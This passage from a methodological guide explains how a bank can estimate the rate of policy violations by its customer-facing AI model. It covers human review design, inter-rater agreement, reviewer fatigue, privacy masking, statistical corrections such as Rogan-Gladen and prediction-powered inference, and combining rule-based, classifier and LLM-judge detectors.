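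Unflagged material that resembles flagged material is another promising group to review. Singh and colleagues took 336 labeled images and found the most similar unlabeled post for each. At least 36 of those 336 posts (10.7%) were unsafe, whereas 21 of the 1,000 random posts (2.1%) were both unsafe and unlabeled. In 22 of the 36, the image classifier had scored the harm at 0.55 or more but below the threshold, which is a good reason to review conversations that score just below a threshold. The other 14 scored high only on features that the service's rules ignored, so a search just below the threshold would have missed them.

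Complaints are too selective a sample to estimate the rate of violations, but they can prove that a target was missed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) make this argument about appeals against content removals in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. Suppose the bank's target is no more than 50 violations a month, and complaints about June's conversations lead it to confirm 60 separate violations. The bank missed its target in June, even if few of the affected customers complained. The complaints would no longer prove this if 10 or more of the 60 weren't real violations, for example because the bank had counted cases where it apologized only out of goodwill.

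The bank must assign each complaint to the month of the conversation rather than the month the complaint arrived. A month with few complaints proves nothing. The argument is purely mathematical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it on any platform's records.

### Instructions and blind labeling

Reviewers need to see all the evidence required to apply the policy. For a suspected leak, that means the whole conversation, the tool calls and the record numbers. Singh and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without seeing the thread it belonged to. They agreed with the service on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies, and often noted that they needed more context. The reviewers, rather than the service, may therefore have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

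Instructions should also cover cases that look alike but need different labels. In the written rules for the REDACT benchmark, Vats and colleagues treat "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record as a disclosure, but not the word "Religion" in a policy on hate speech. The bank's reviewers need a "can't tell" option, or they will have to guess when the log is incomplete.

In blind labeling, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the detector's. Lambros and Wilson did this when they checked how accurately three language models had sorted security incidents. Their reviewer labeled each incident from its text, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision.

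Seeing a model's labels first can change which labels reviewers choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, with five workers for each quotation. When workers had no help, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them.

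Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions didn't save the workers time, but made them more confident. The themes were subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so trained reviewers applying a precise rule would probably defer less to suggestions. Even so, if a bank showed its reviewers the detector's label, measured precision could rise without any improvement in the detector.

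The bank should mix unflagged conversations into the review queue and leave both kinds unmarked. If the queue contains only flagged conversations, reviewers will know that the detector flagged each one, even if its result is hidden.

A language model's label is still useful after reviewers have made their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators saw the model's labels only after they had finished theirs, and the model had found some examples they had missed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) suggests showing reviewers two conflicting outputs, because people can easily accept a single suggestion without much thought.

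Some studies save effort by showing reviewers the model's labels instead of having them label blind. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a language model to find signs of problems such as homelessness in UK police logs. One reviewer then checked the model's labels for 250 passages. The reviewer confirmed at least 96% of the labels that reported no evidence, though seeing the labels may have raised that figure. Relins and Birks argue that the largest corrections concerned obvious mistakes, such as treating a hotel stay as homelessness, which any competent reviewer would catch.

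### Double review and Cohen's kappa

In double review, two people label the same conversation independently. If they disagree, a third person decides, ideally by consulting the written policy. Singh and colleagues used this method, and their first two reviewers agreed on 91.4% of 2,000 posts.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who approved every conversation without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

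κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each used the same number of each label but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

The two people who checked the sensitivity levels of 510 items in REDACT agreed 90.5% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.25. Putting both figures into the formula gives the chance agreement:

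(0.905 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.873

The annotators would have agreed on about 87% of items by chance, so their actual agreement was only about 3 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 13. Chance agreement is that high when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, if both people accepted the assigned level for 93% of items, they would agree by chance on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 87%. Each would then have rejected the assigned level for about 36 of the 510 items, but both would have rejected it for only about 11.

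The Bluesky reviewers had almost the same raw agreement, but their kappa was 0.80. Half of the posts they reviewed came from the labeled set, so both answers were common and chance agreement was only about 56%.

The bank's random samples will resemble the first case. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations and each finds 10 violations, but only five are the same. They agree on 99.9% of the conversations, but kappa is 0.50. The bank should report kappa together with how many violations each reviewer found and how many both found, since those counts make the disagreement over violations obvious.

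Agreement also varies with the kind of content. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), two annotators marked details in hospital summaries that could identify a patient indirectly. Their agreement, measured as F1, was 0.87 overall but 0.41 in the hardest category. The bank should therefore calculate agreement separately for personal data, unequal treatment and advice.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers can agree on a label and still be wrong. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) found that the annotators of a set of hospital notes had consistently overlooked local identifiers, such as codes for operating rooms and abbreviations for hospitals. When experts relabeled the 10 notes with the largest discrepancies, they added 227 items to the roughly 1,530 already labeled. One detection method's measured recall on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, because it had missed many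 of the same items as the annotators. Those notes were the worst cases, so the gap was probably smaller in the rest.

People do much better on familiar identifiers. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), two physicians each found about 99% of the dates and caregivers' names in hospital notes. Such items are common in those notes, whereas a reviewer of random bank conversations sees about one violation per 1,000 conversations.

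Reviewers may miss more violations when violations are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. If the bank's reviewers missed 30% of violations, they would find 7 of the 10 in a sample of 10,000 conversations, and the bank would report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

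Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people answer "absent" much more readily when targets are rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be too high.

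It isn't clear how far this applies to reading chats. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they sometimes applied it more broadly. A bank reviewer who sees almost no violations might start flagging harmless replies.

The bank can measure either tendency by planting invented conversations whose correct labels it knows. Airports similarly add fake threats to X-ray images, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted violations and wrongly flag 2 of 50 harmless look-alikes, the bank has a rough estimate of both error rates. It must leave the planted conversations out of its violation count.

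Reviewers can also become less consistent over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana. The students' agreement, measured by a variant of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The decline is not visible in the overall figure of 0.76, which counts as excellent by convention. Two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

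The best predictor of the decline in agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Working faster didn't explain the decline. But the longest gaps came in the later batches, near exams and deadlines, so fatigue or distraction could have caused both the gaps and the lower agreement. Because the study had only three students, it is better evidence for checking agreement every week than for any particular cause.

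Limiting reviewers' working time may make their labels more reliable. The annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of Bengali memes, worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks. They labeled at most about 50 memes a day because they had reported losing concentration beyond that. If each conversation took two minutes, a reviewer could label about 22 of the bank's conversations in a 45-minute block.

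### When competent reviewers disagree

Some disagreements come from carelessness and others from ambiguous cases. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", partly because political comments in Setswana are often indirect. The bank had similar cases, such as "Many customers with your balance choose the share fund" before its policy covered that sentence. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether it was a recommendation, and more training wouldn't have helped because the policy didn't give an answer.

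Teams often settle such cases by majority vote. This works well if reviewers are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of recognizing a certain kind of violation, a majority will recognize it about 90% of the time. But if a rule is unintuitive and each reviewer has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to 35%. Similarly, in the Cisco study of labeling definitions, three of four annotators passed the request for a pirated film.

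The result also depends on how many workers must agree. When Schroeder and colleagues required four of the five unassisted workers to agree instead of three, the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers confirmed fell from 40% to 24%. Requiring all five reduced it to 8%.

The bank should settle questions of fact by checking the records, not by taking a vote. If one reviewer checks the record number and sees that an address belongs to another customer, that reviewer is right even if two colleagues passed the reply. For questions of judgment, the person responsible for the policy should decide and add the decision to the list of edge cases.

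Until then, the bank can report a range. Suppose three reviewers read 100 suspicious replies. All three call 70 of them violations, two call another 20 violations, and only one calls the last 10 violations. A majority vote gives 90 violations, but "70 to 100, depending on how the policy is read" is more informative for managers. Some categories may need to be merged instead. Lambros and Wilson's human reviewers had trouble separating misinformation, weaponized AI and attacks through images or video, because one deepfake can be all three.

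### The privacy cost of human review

Every review shows a customer's conversation to someone the customer didn't choose to tell. About 30% of the bank's conversations contain personal data, so reviewing a random sample of 10,000 would expose that data in about 3,000 conversations, and double review would show each one to at least two people. The bank can limit this exposure by restricting who reviews, keeping the sample no larger than the estimate requires, and masking personal data before review.

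Masking reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) notes that automatic tools always miss some identifiers, and that practitioners treat a recall of about 95% as acceptable for medical text. If the bank's 3,000 conversations contained four identifiers each, a tool with that recall would leave about 600 of the 12,000 visible.

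Masking also removes information that reviewers need. *Morpheus* (2026), which tests a system for masking Greek clinical notes, reports that the system removed 96.6% of identifiers but also deleted or altered 2.8% of the medical details it was supposed to keep. In Relins and Birks's study, the police force removed every word that wasn't on an approved list before the researchers saw the logs. This removed 6.9% of all words, and the researchers warn that some of those words may have been evidence of the problems they were trying to count.

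At the bank, the masked text may itself be the violation. A reviewer who sees only "Your new card will go to [ADDRESS]" can't tell whether the address belongs to the right Maria Lopez. Masks that keep whose record the data came from and who received it would solve this. If the reviewer sees "[ADDRESS, record 5521]" in a conversation with customer 8830, they can identify the leak without seeing the address. Wrong advice needs a different exception to masking, because a reviewer can't check a fee if the software has masked every number.

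Reviewers will still need the original text in some cases. They could request it for one conversation at a time, with a stated reason and an entry in an access log. If reviewers unmask most of what they read, the masks are protecting very few customers and the bank should improve them.

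## How are flags and human labels turned into an estimated violation rate?

The bank uses human labels to learn how often its detector is wrong. It can then convert its 10,940 flags into an estimated violation rate, though some methods need far more labels than others.

### Correcting the flagged share

With *v* for the violation rate, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), the earlier formula for the share flagged becomes

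share flagged = *r* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *v*)

Solving this for *v* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*v* = (share flagged + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The bank's detector flags 1.094% of conversations, with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The formula returns the true rate of 0.1%:

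(0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 / 0.94 = 0.001

But the bank has to estimate the specificity, and a small error makes the result badly wrong. The table shows the result when the bank enters 99% but the true specificity is slightly different. The true violation rate is 0.1% in every row.

| True specificity | Share flagged | Rate the formula reports |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.59% | 0.63% |
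| 99.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 99.2% | 0.89% | −0.11% |

The formula is fragile because it subtracts the expected share of false flags from the share flagged, and the two are nearly equal. It treats the whole difference as violations, including any error in the specificity. Errors in recall matter much less. If the true recall were 85% instead of 95%, the formula would give 0.09%.

If the bank measured the detector's specificity on 1,000 acceptable conversations, it could not reliably tell 99% from 98.5% or 99.2%. To estimate the violation rate to within 0.05 percentage points, it would need about 172,000 labeled acceptable conversations. Reviewers could reach the same precision without the detector by reading a random sample of about 15,000 conversations.

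At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the measured rate without this correction. As a rule of thumb, they apply it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. At the bank, the false-positive rate is 91% of the measured rate, so the uncorrected rate is unusable and the corrected rate is unstable.

### Reading flagged and unflagged conversations separately

The bank can avoid estimating specificity by sampling from the two groups that the detector creates. This is a stratified estimate:

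1. Of the 10,940 flagged conversations, reviewers read 400 at random and find 35 violations, or 8.75%. That implies about 957 violations among the flags.
2. Of the 989,060 unflagged conversations, they read 2,000 at random and find none. That implies zero violations.
3. The total is 957, or a rate of 0.096%.

The estimate is close to the true 1,000 and took about 80 hours of reading. A random sample of 2,400 conversations from the full set would probably have contained only two or three violations.

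The estimate has a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the flagged group runs from about 700 to 1,300 violations. By the rule of three, finding none in 2,000 unflagged conversations means the rate in that group could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 1,480 more violations. Adding the limits gives a total between about 700 and 2,780, or 0.07% to 0.28% of all conversations, with at least 90% confidence.

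Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged group because it is so large. Each flagged conversation that reviewers read represents 27 in its group, while each unflagged one represents 495. The detector actually misses 50 violations, so the reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding at least one in the 2,000 unflagged conversations they read. If they find one, the estimate jumps from about 957 to 1,452, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Reading more flagged conversations wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. To show that the unflagged group contains no more than 100 violations, the bank would have to read about 29,700 unflagged conversations and find no violations, which would take almost 1,000 hours.

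Classifier scores can guide the choice of what to read more precisely than a simple split can. Dobi and colleagues sample riskier content more often, then weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a conversation with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Over a year at Pinterest, favoring riskier content raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone.

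Weighting can favor risky content too strongly. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With such extreme weights, a violation with a low risk score can dominate the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

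Prediction-powered inference starts from a random sample that people have labeled and uses the detector to make the result more precise. The detector processes all the traffic, so the bank knows whether the sample happened to contain too many or too few flagged conversations. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the sample)

where the weight λ reflects how much a flag says about the chance of a violation.

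Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find 12 violations (0.12%). The detector flags 115 of the same conversations (1.15%) and 1.094% of all traffic. The sample has a slightly higher flag rate than overall traffic, so it probably has a slightly higher violation rate as well. The best λ is roughly the difference between the violation rates of flagged and unflagged conversations, which is 0.087 here. The estimate becomes 0.12% − 0.087 × 0.056% = 0.115%.

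The original version of the method sets λ to 1, which treats every extra flag as an extra violation. For the bank, it would give an estimate of 0.064% and need about ten times as many human labels as a plain random sample to reach the same precision, so λ needs to be tuned.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the tuned method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction about equal to the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. For yes/no flags, the bank can calculate this fraction from the violation rate, recall and specificity. The table uses a recall of 95% throughout.

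| Violation rate | False-positive rate | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 86% |
| 10% | 1% | 85% |

With its current detector, the bank would save about 800 labels out of 10,000, or 27 hours of reading. The saving is large only when false flags are rare compared with violations. If the bank measured something more common, such as replies that leave out a required warning, the same detector could replace most of the human labels.

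The rule also applies to comparisons. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used it to compare machine-translation systems on the same texts in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. The number of human labels saved depended on how well the differences between the systems' automatic scores tracked the differences between their human scores. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save labels, because the method needs only a strong relationship, whether positive or negative. To compare two versions of its assistant, the bank could send both the same requests and have people label some of the reply pairs.

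A bank with several detectors could also choose which items people label. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each item to a suitable set of cheap or expensive predictors, then concentrating human labels on the items where those predictors leave the most uncertainty.

### How the corrections performed in tests

Bias and coverage both matter when testing such methods. Bias is the average error of the estimate, and coverage is how often the confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

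Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected score is too high when the outcome is rare and too low when it is common. At the bank's error rates, the flagged share is too high whenever fewer than about 17% of conversations contain a violation. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, intervals that included the uncertainty in the judge's error rates contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

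An interval can have correct coverage and still be too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but not for a violation rate near 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on violations and acceptable conversations doesn't help at any violation rate if it is right less than 85% of the time. At a violation rate of 0.1%, it has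 to be right about 99.9% of the time to help.

Prediction-powered inference usually gives narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples even the original, untuned version is more precise whenever the judge makes mistakes. They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with two LLM judges and human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons at a time. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, with coverage close to 90%. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value but were 76 to 96 points wide.

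For yes/no labels, the tuned method is equivalent in large samples to splitting a random sample into flagged and unflagged conversations and estimating the violation rate in each. The bank's stratified estimate also uses human labels for a much larger share of the flagged conversations, which is a big advantage when violations are rare. The simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues did not cover that case, since their lowest true rate was 10%.

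### How much judges differ

Using any of these methods requires knowing how the particular judge behaves, and judges differ widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 model responses to harmful requests. Three people had labeled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for this benchmark, and the other three were small general models given a short written criterion. The last column follows from Gao's other figures.

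| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share it reports as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The reported rate ranged from 3% to 53% for the same responses. A company that checked only precision might choose Qwen2.5-7B, which misses more than four in five harmful responses. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have improved the general models, and larger models would probably do better too.

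Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision to remove false flags. This doesn't account for missed violations, and the precision has to be measured on the same traffic as the reported rate. The bank's detector has a precision of 99% on a test set where half the conversations are violations. Multiplying its flagged share by that figure would give a rate of 1.08%, about eleven times too high.

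Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. When a model was wrong about an answer, it tended to be wrong every time. On the main set of answers, ten judgments gave only as much information as one to two independent ones. The 95% intervals for the false-positive rate from a standard statistical model that treated the ten as independent never contained the true value in any of 42 settings.

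Human labels on 10% of the answers helped much more, reducing the average error in the estimated rate from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7 in the 35 settings where the judge was better than guessing. Zhang and Martinez note that this overstates the benefit. They chose the labeled answers so that the share of correct ones matched the whole sample, which a bank can't do without already knowing the rate.

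### Sharing calibration between models

Measuring a judge's error rates against human labels is called calibration. Since labels are expensive, a bank that replaces its assistant's model may want to reuse the old calibration. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between two models.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the lead estimated by each method when Mistral Large was the judge.

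| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared calibration picked the wrong model as better with high confidence, and its error was larger than the raw score's. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one and is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Here it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a number that small magnifies every error. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better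 model, but it overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and not sharing calibration if the two values clearly differ. This check can still miss problems. In math, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The check would be even less reassuring at the bank. If a new assistant lowered the detector's specificity from 99% to 98.5%, J would fall only from 0.94 to 0.935, but the reported violation rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.63%. When violations are rare, the bank needs to compare the false-positive rates directly, using far more labels than a comparison of J would suggest.

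### When the metric moves but the assistant doesn't

A change in customers can have the same effect as a change of model. Suppose 50,000 of the bank's monthly conversations are about payment references. None contains a violation, but the detector wrongly flags 10% of them because the references look like card numbers. If a new payment system doubles those conversations to 100,000 while total traffic stays the same, flags rise from 10,940 to about 15,700. With the old specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction then gives a rate of 0.6%, although there are still 1,000 violations.

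A fresh sample of flags would prevent this mistake. Of 400 flags from the new month, about 24 would be violations instead of 35, so the estimate would again be about 950 violations among the flags. Using last month's precision of 8.7% would have given an estimate of about 1,360.

Old labels can also hide a real change. Suppose the true rate doubles to 0.2% while the detector's recall and specificity stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old calibration, gives 0.2%. Tuned prediction-powered inference with last month's labels gives only about 0.11%, because it assumes that a typical month still looks like the old sample. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased when only the true rate changed, but the original version of prediction-powered inference did not. To rely on the correction, though, the bank would have to know that only the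 true rate had changed, and it can't learn that from flags.

Which labels the bank needs to renew depends on what changed:

| Change | Labels it can keep | Labels it must renew |
|---|---|---|
| New detector or judge | Human labels on current traffic, after running the new version on the same conversations | None, if the bank recorded each conversation's chance of selection |
| New assistant model | Old labels, but only for testing detectors | Random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations with the new model |
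| New customer mix | Error rates for each topic, if a check shows they haven't changed | Random samples of current flagged and unflagged conversations |
| New policy | Labels in categories the change doesn't affect | Labels in the affected categories, including some from earlier months |

Suppliers sometimes update a hosted judge without the customer asking. The bank can detect this by running the judge every week on the same set of labeled conversations. A clear shift in the flags means that the judge has changed. Dobi and colleagues use a fixed model version where possible and record the versions of the model, instructions and policy used for each estimate.

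Pinterest's team also checks a sudden rise for labeling errors before trusting it. After an alert, they rerun the labeler on the same items and send the positive items that most influence the estimate to human experts. If the labeler was at fault, they remeasure its error rates, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction and recalculate the affected days. In many policy areas, labeling quality and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, so a larger sample alone would not make the trend more reliable.

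## How should rules, classifiers and human review be combined?

The bank estimated its violation rate with one detector, but no single detector covers the whole policy. A rule that compares record numbers can't detect investment advice. An LLM judge can, but it may be too expensive to run on every reply. Once the bank runs several detectors, it has to decide what to do when only one flags a reply.

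### Union, intersection and cascade

The bank could flag a conversation when any detector fires (a union) or only when all of them do (an intersection). Suppose it has two detectors, each with a recall of 90%. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of the 10% that the first missed, so the union misses 1% and its recall is 99%. But a case that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, the union misses 6% and its recall is 94%.

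If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable conversations, their union, which flags a conversation when either detector does, wrongly flags up to 2%. Their intersection, which requires both detectors to flag it, wrongly flags only 0.01% if their errors are independent, but recall falls to 81%.

In a cascade, a less expensive check selects the cases that a more expensive one examines. The table applies all three methods to the bank's 1,000 violations and 999,000 acceptable conversations. "Shared errors" means the second detector misses 60% of what the first missed and repeats half of its false flags. In the last row, an LLM judge reads every conversation flagged in the union with shared errors and confirms 95% of the real violations and 10% of the false flags.

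| | Violations flagged | Acceptable conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Union, independent errors | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Union, shared errors | 940 | 14,985 | 5.9% |
| Intersection, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Intersection, shared errors | 860 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Union, then a judge | 893 | 1,499 | 37% |

The judge reads only 15,925 conversations, or 1.6% of the total. It can't catch the 60 violations that both detectors missed, because it never receives them.

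Several systems for finding personal data work this way. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) describes one that keeps an item only if a language model confirms it, which removes many numbers that match a pattern by coincidence. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) pools candidates from Presidio and several runs of a trained language model, then verifies each one. Pooling caught items that a single run would have missed, but it also added false positives, especially for identifiers that mix letters and digits. The verifier removed only some of these errors, so the bank should measure how many false positives its own judge removes.

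### Which cases to send on

A cascade can also send on only the cases the cheap check is unsure about. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per case, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the cascade sends on a share *p*, its average cost is *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂. This is less than *c*₂, the cost of using the costly check every time, only if

*p* < 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂

*CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, uses this formula. In one test, its fast classifier was right 94.8% of the time. When it left the 15% of cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 undecided, its accuracy on the rest was 99.6%.

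That range would work badly for the bank, because almost all of its conversations should score close to zero. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side sends on conversations that score from 0.10 to 0.20, which are borderline. A margin of 0.15 sends on those that score from 0 to 0.30, which would include nearly all of the bank's conversations.

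A cascade can also save less computation than it seems to. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) paired a small model that detects both unsafe content and personal data with YuFeng-XGuard, a guardrail more than 50 times its size. On a test of unsafe replies, the small model scored an F1 of 49.1% alone. Sending 35% of replies to the large model raised this to 65.0%, and sending 58% raised it to 70.2%. The large model alone scored 79.2%.

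The small model took 0.020 seconds per request and the large one 0.051, so by the formula the cascade saves time only if it sends fewer than 61% of cases to the large model. At 58%, it saves about 3% of the time and loses 9 points of F1. These times are for single requests, and the small model's speed advantage would probably be larger on a busy server that processes requests in batches. The bank should put its own figures into the formula before it builds a cascade.

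### Do detectors miss the same violations?

Adding a second LLM judge often helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make many of the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, so replacing two judges with better ones could make their errors overlap more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels of LLM judges gave only as much information as two or three independent judges would, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

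Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that judges of AI agents' actions made correlated errors even when they came from different companies. It also cites Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently.

Combining different kinds of detector is more promising. Zafar and Nowaczyk argue that rules, trained models and language models fail on largely different inputs, and they recommend running all three. Their results support this for phone numbers and social security numbers, but less so for locations. In messy text, Presidio missed 54% of locations and the language model missed 53%. Together they would miss 7% of locations even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, and 29% if their misses were independent.

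### Estimating what both detectors missed

The overlap between two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose reviewers remove the false flags and find that rules caught 400 violations, a classifier caught 600, and 300 of those were caught by both. Together, the two detectors caught 400 + 600 − 300 = 700 different violations.

The classifier found 300 of the rules' 400, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all violations, its 600 imply a total of 600 / 0.75 = 800, so both detectors missed 100. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many of a second catch have marks:

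total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The formula assumes that violations the rules found are no easier for the classifier to find than any others. If both detectors find the same easy cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose the bank has another 200 violations that neither detector can find, such as recommendations of accounts that don't suit the customer. The true total is then 1,000 and the detectors missed 300, but the estimate is still 800.

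Partly shared blind spots can be just as misleading. The two detectors with 90% recall and shared errors each find 900 of the 1,000 violations, with 860 found by both, so together they find 940. The estimated total is 900 × 900 / 860 = 942. The bank would therefore conclude that it had missed about two violations, when it had missed 60.

The estimate will also be far too high if the rules mostly find card numbers and the classifier mostly finds names, because the overlap will be small. The bank should therefore calculate it separately for each kind of violation and treat it as a reason to investigate. Only a random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal violations that no detector can find.

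### A comparison of four gatekeepers

*Safer Reasoning Traces*, from March 2026, is the most detailed comparison of detectors on the same leaks. In each test, a language model was asked to recall an invented personal detail from its prompt while reasoning step by step. The study ran 100 such tests for each of 11 types of data on six models, and checked which leaks each of four kinds of detector caught: rules, a simple word-based classifier, the trained model GLiNER2 and an LLM judge.

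The rules caught every leaked email address, card number and MAC address (a device's hardware identifier). They caught no names, job titles or company names. In the detailed results, GLiNER2 caught 5,536 of 5,697 leaks, or 97%. Of its 161 misses, 99 were MAC addresses, which the rules always caught, so a union of the two would have missed at most 62 leaks, or 1.1%. (The study's summary gives GLiNER2 an average recall of only 56%, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results.)

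The union would also have kept GLiNER2's false flags. In the card-number tests, DeepSeek-R1 leaked a card number in one of 100 replies, and GLiNER2's F1 of 0.02 implies that it flagged all 100.

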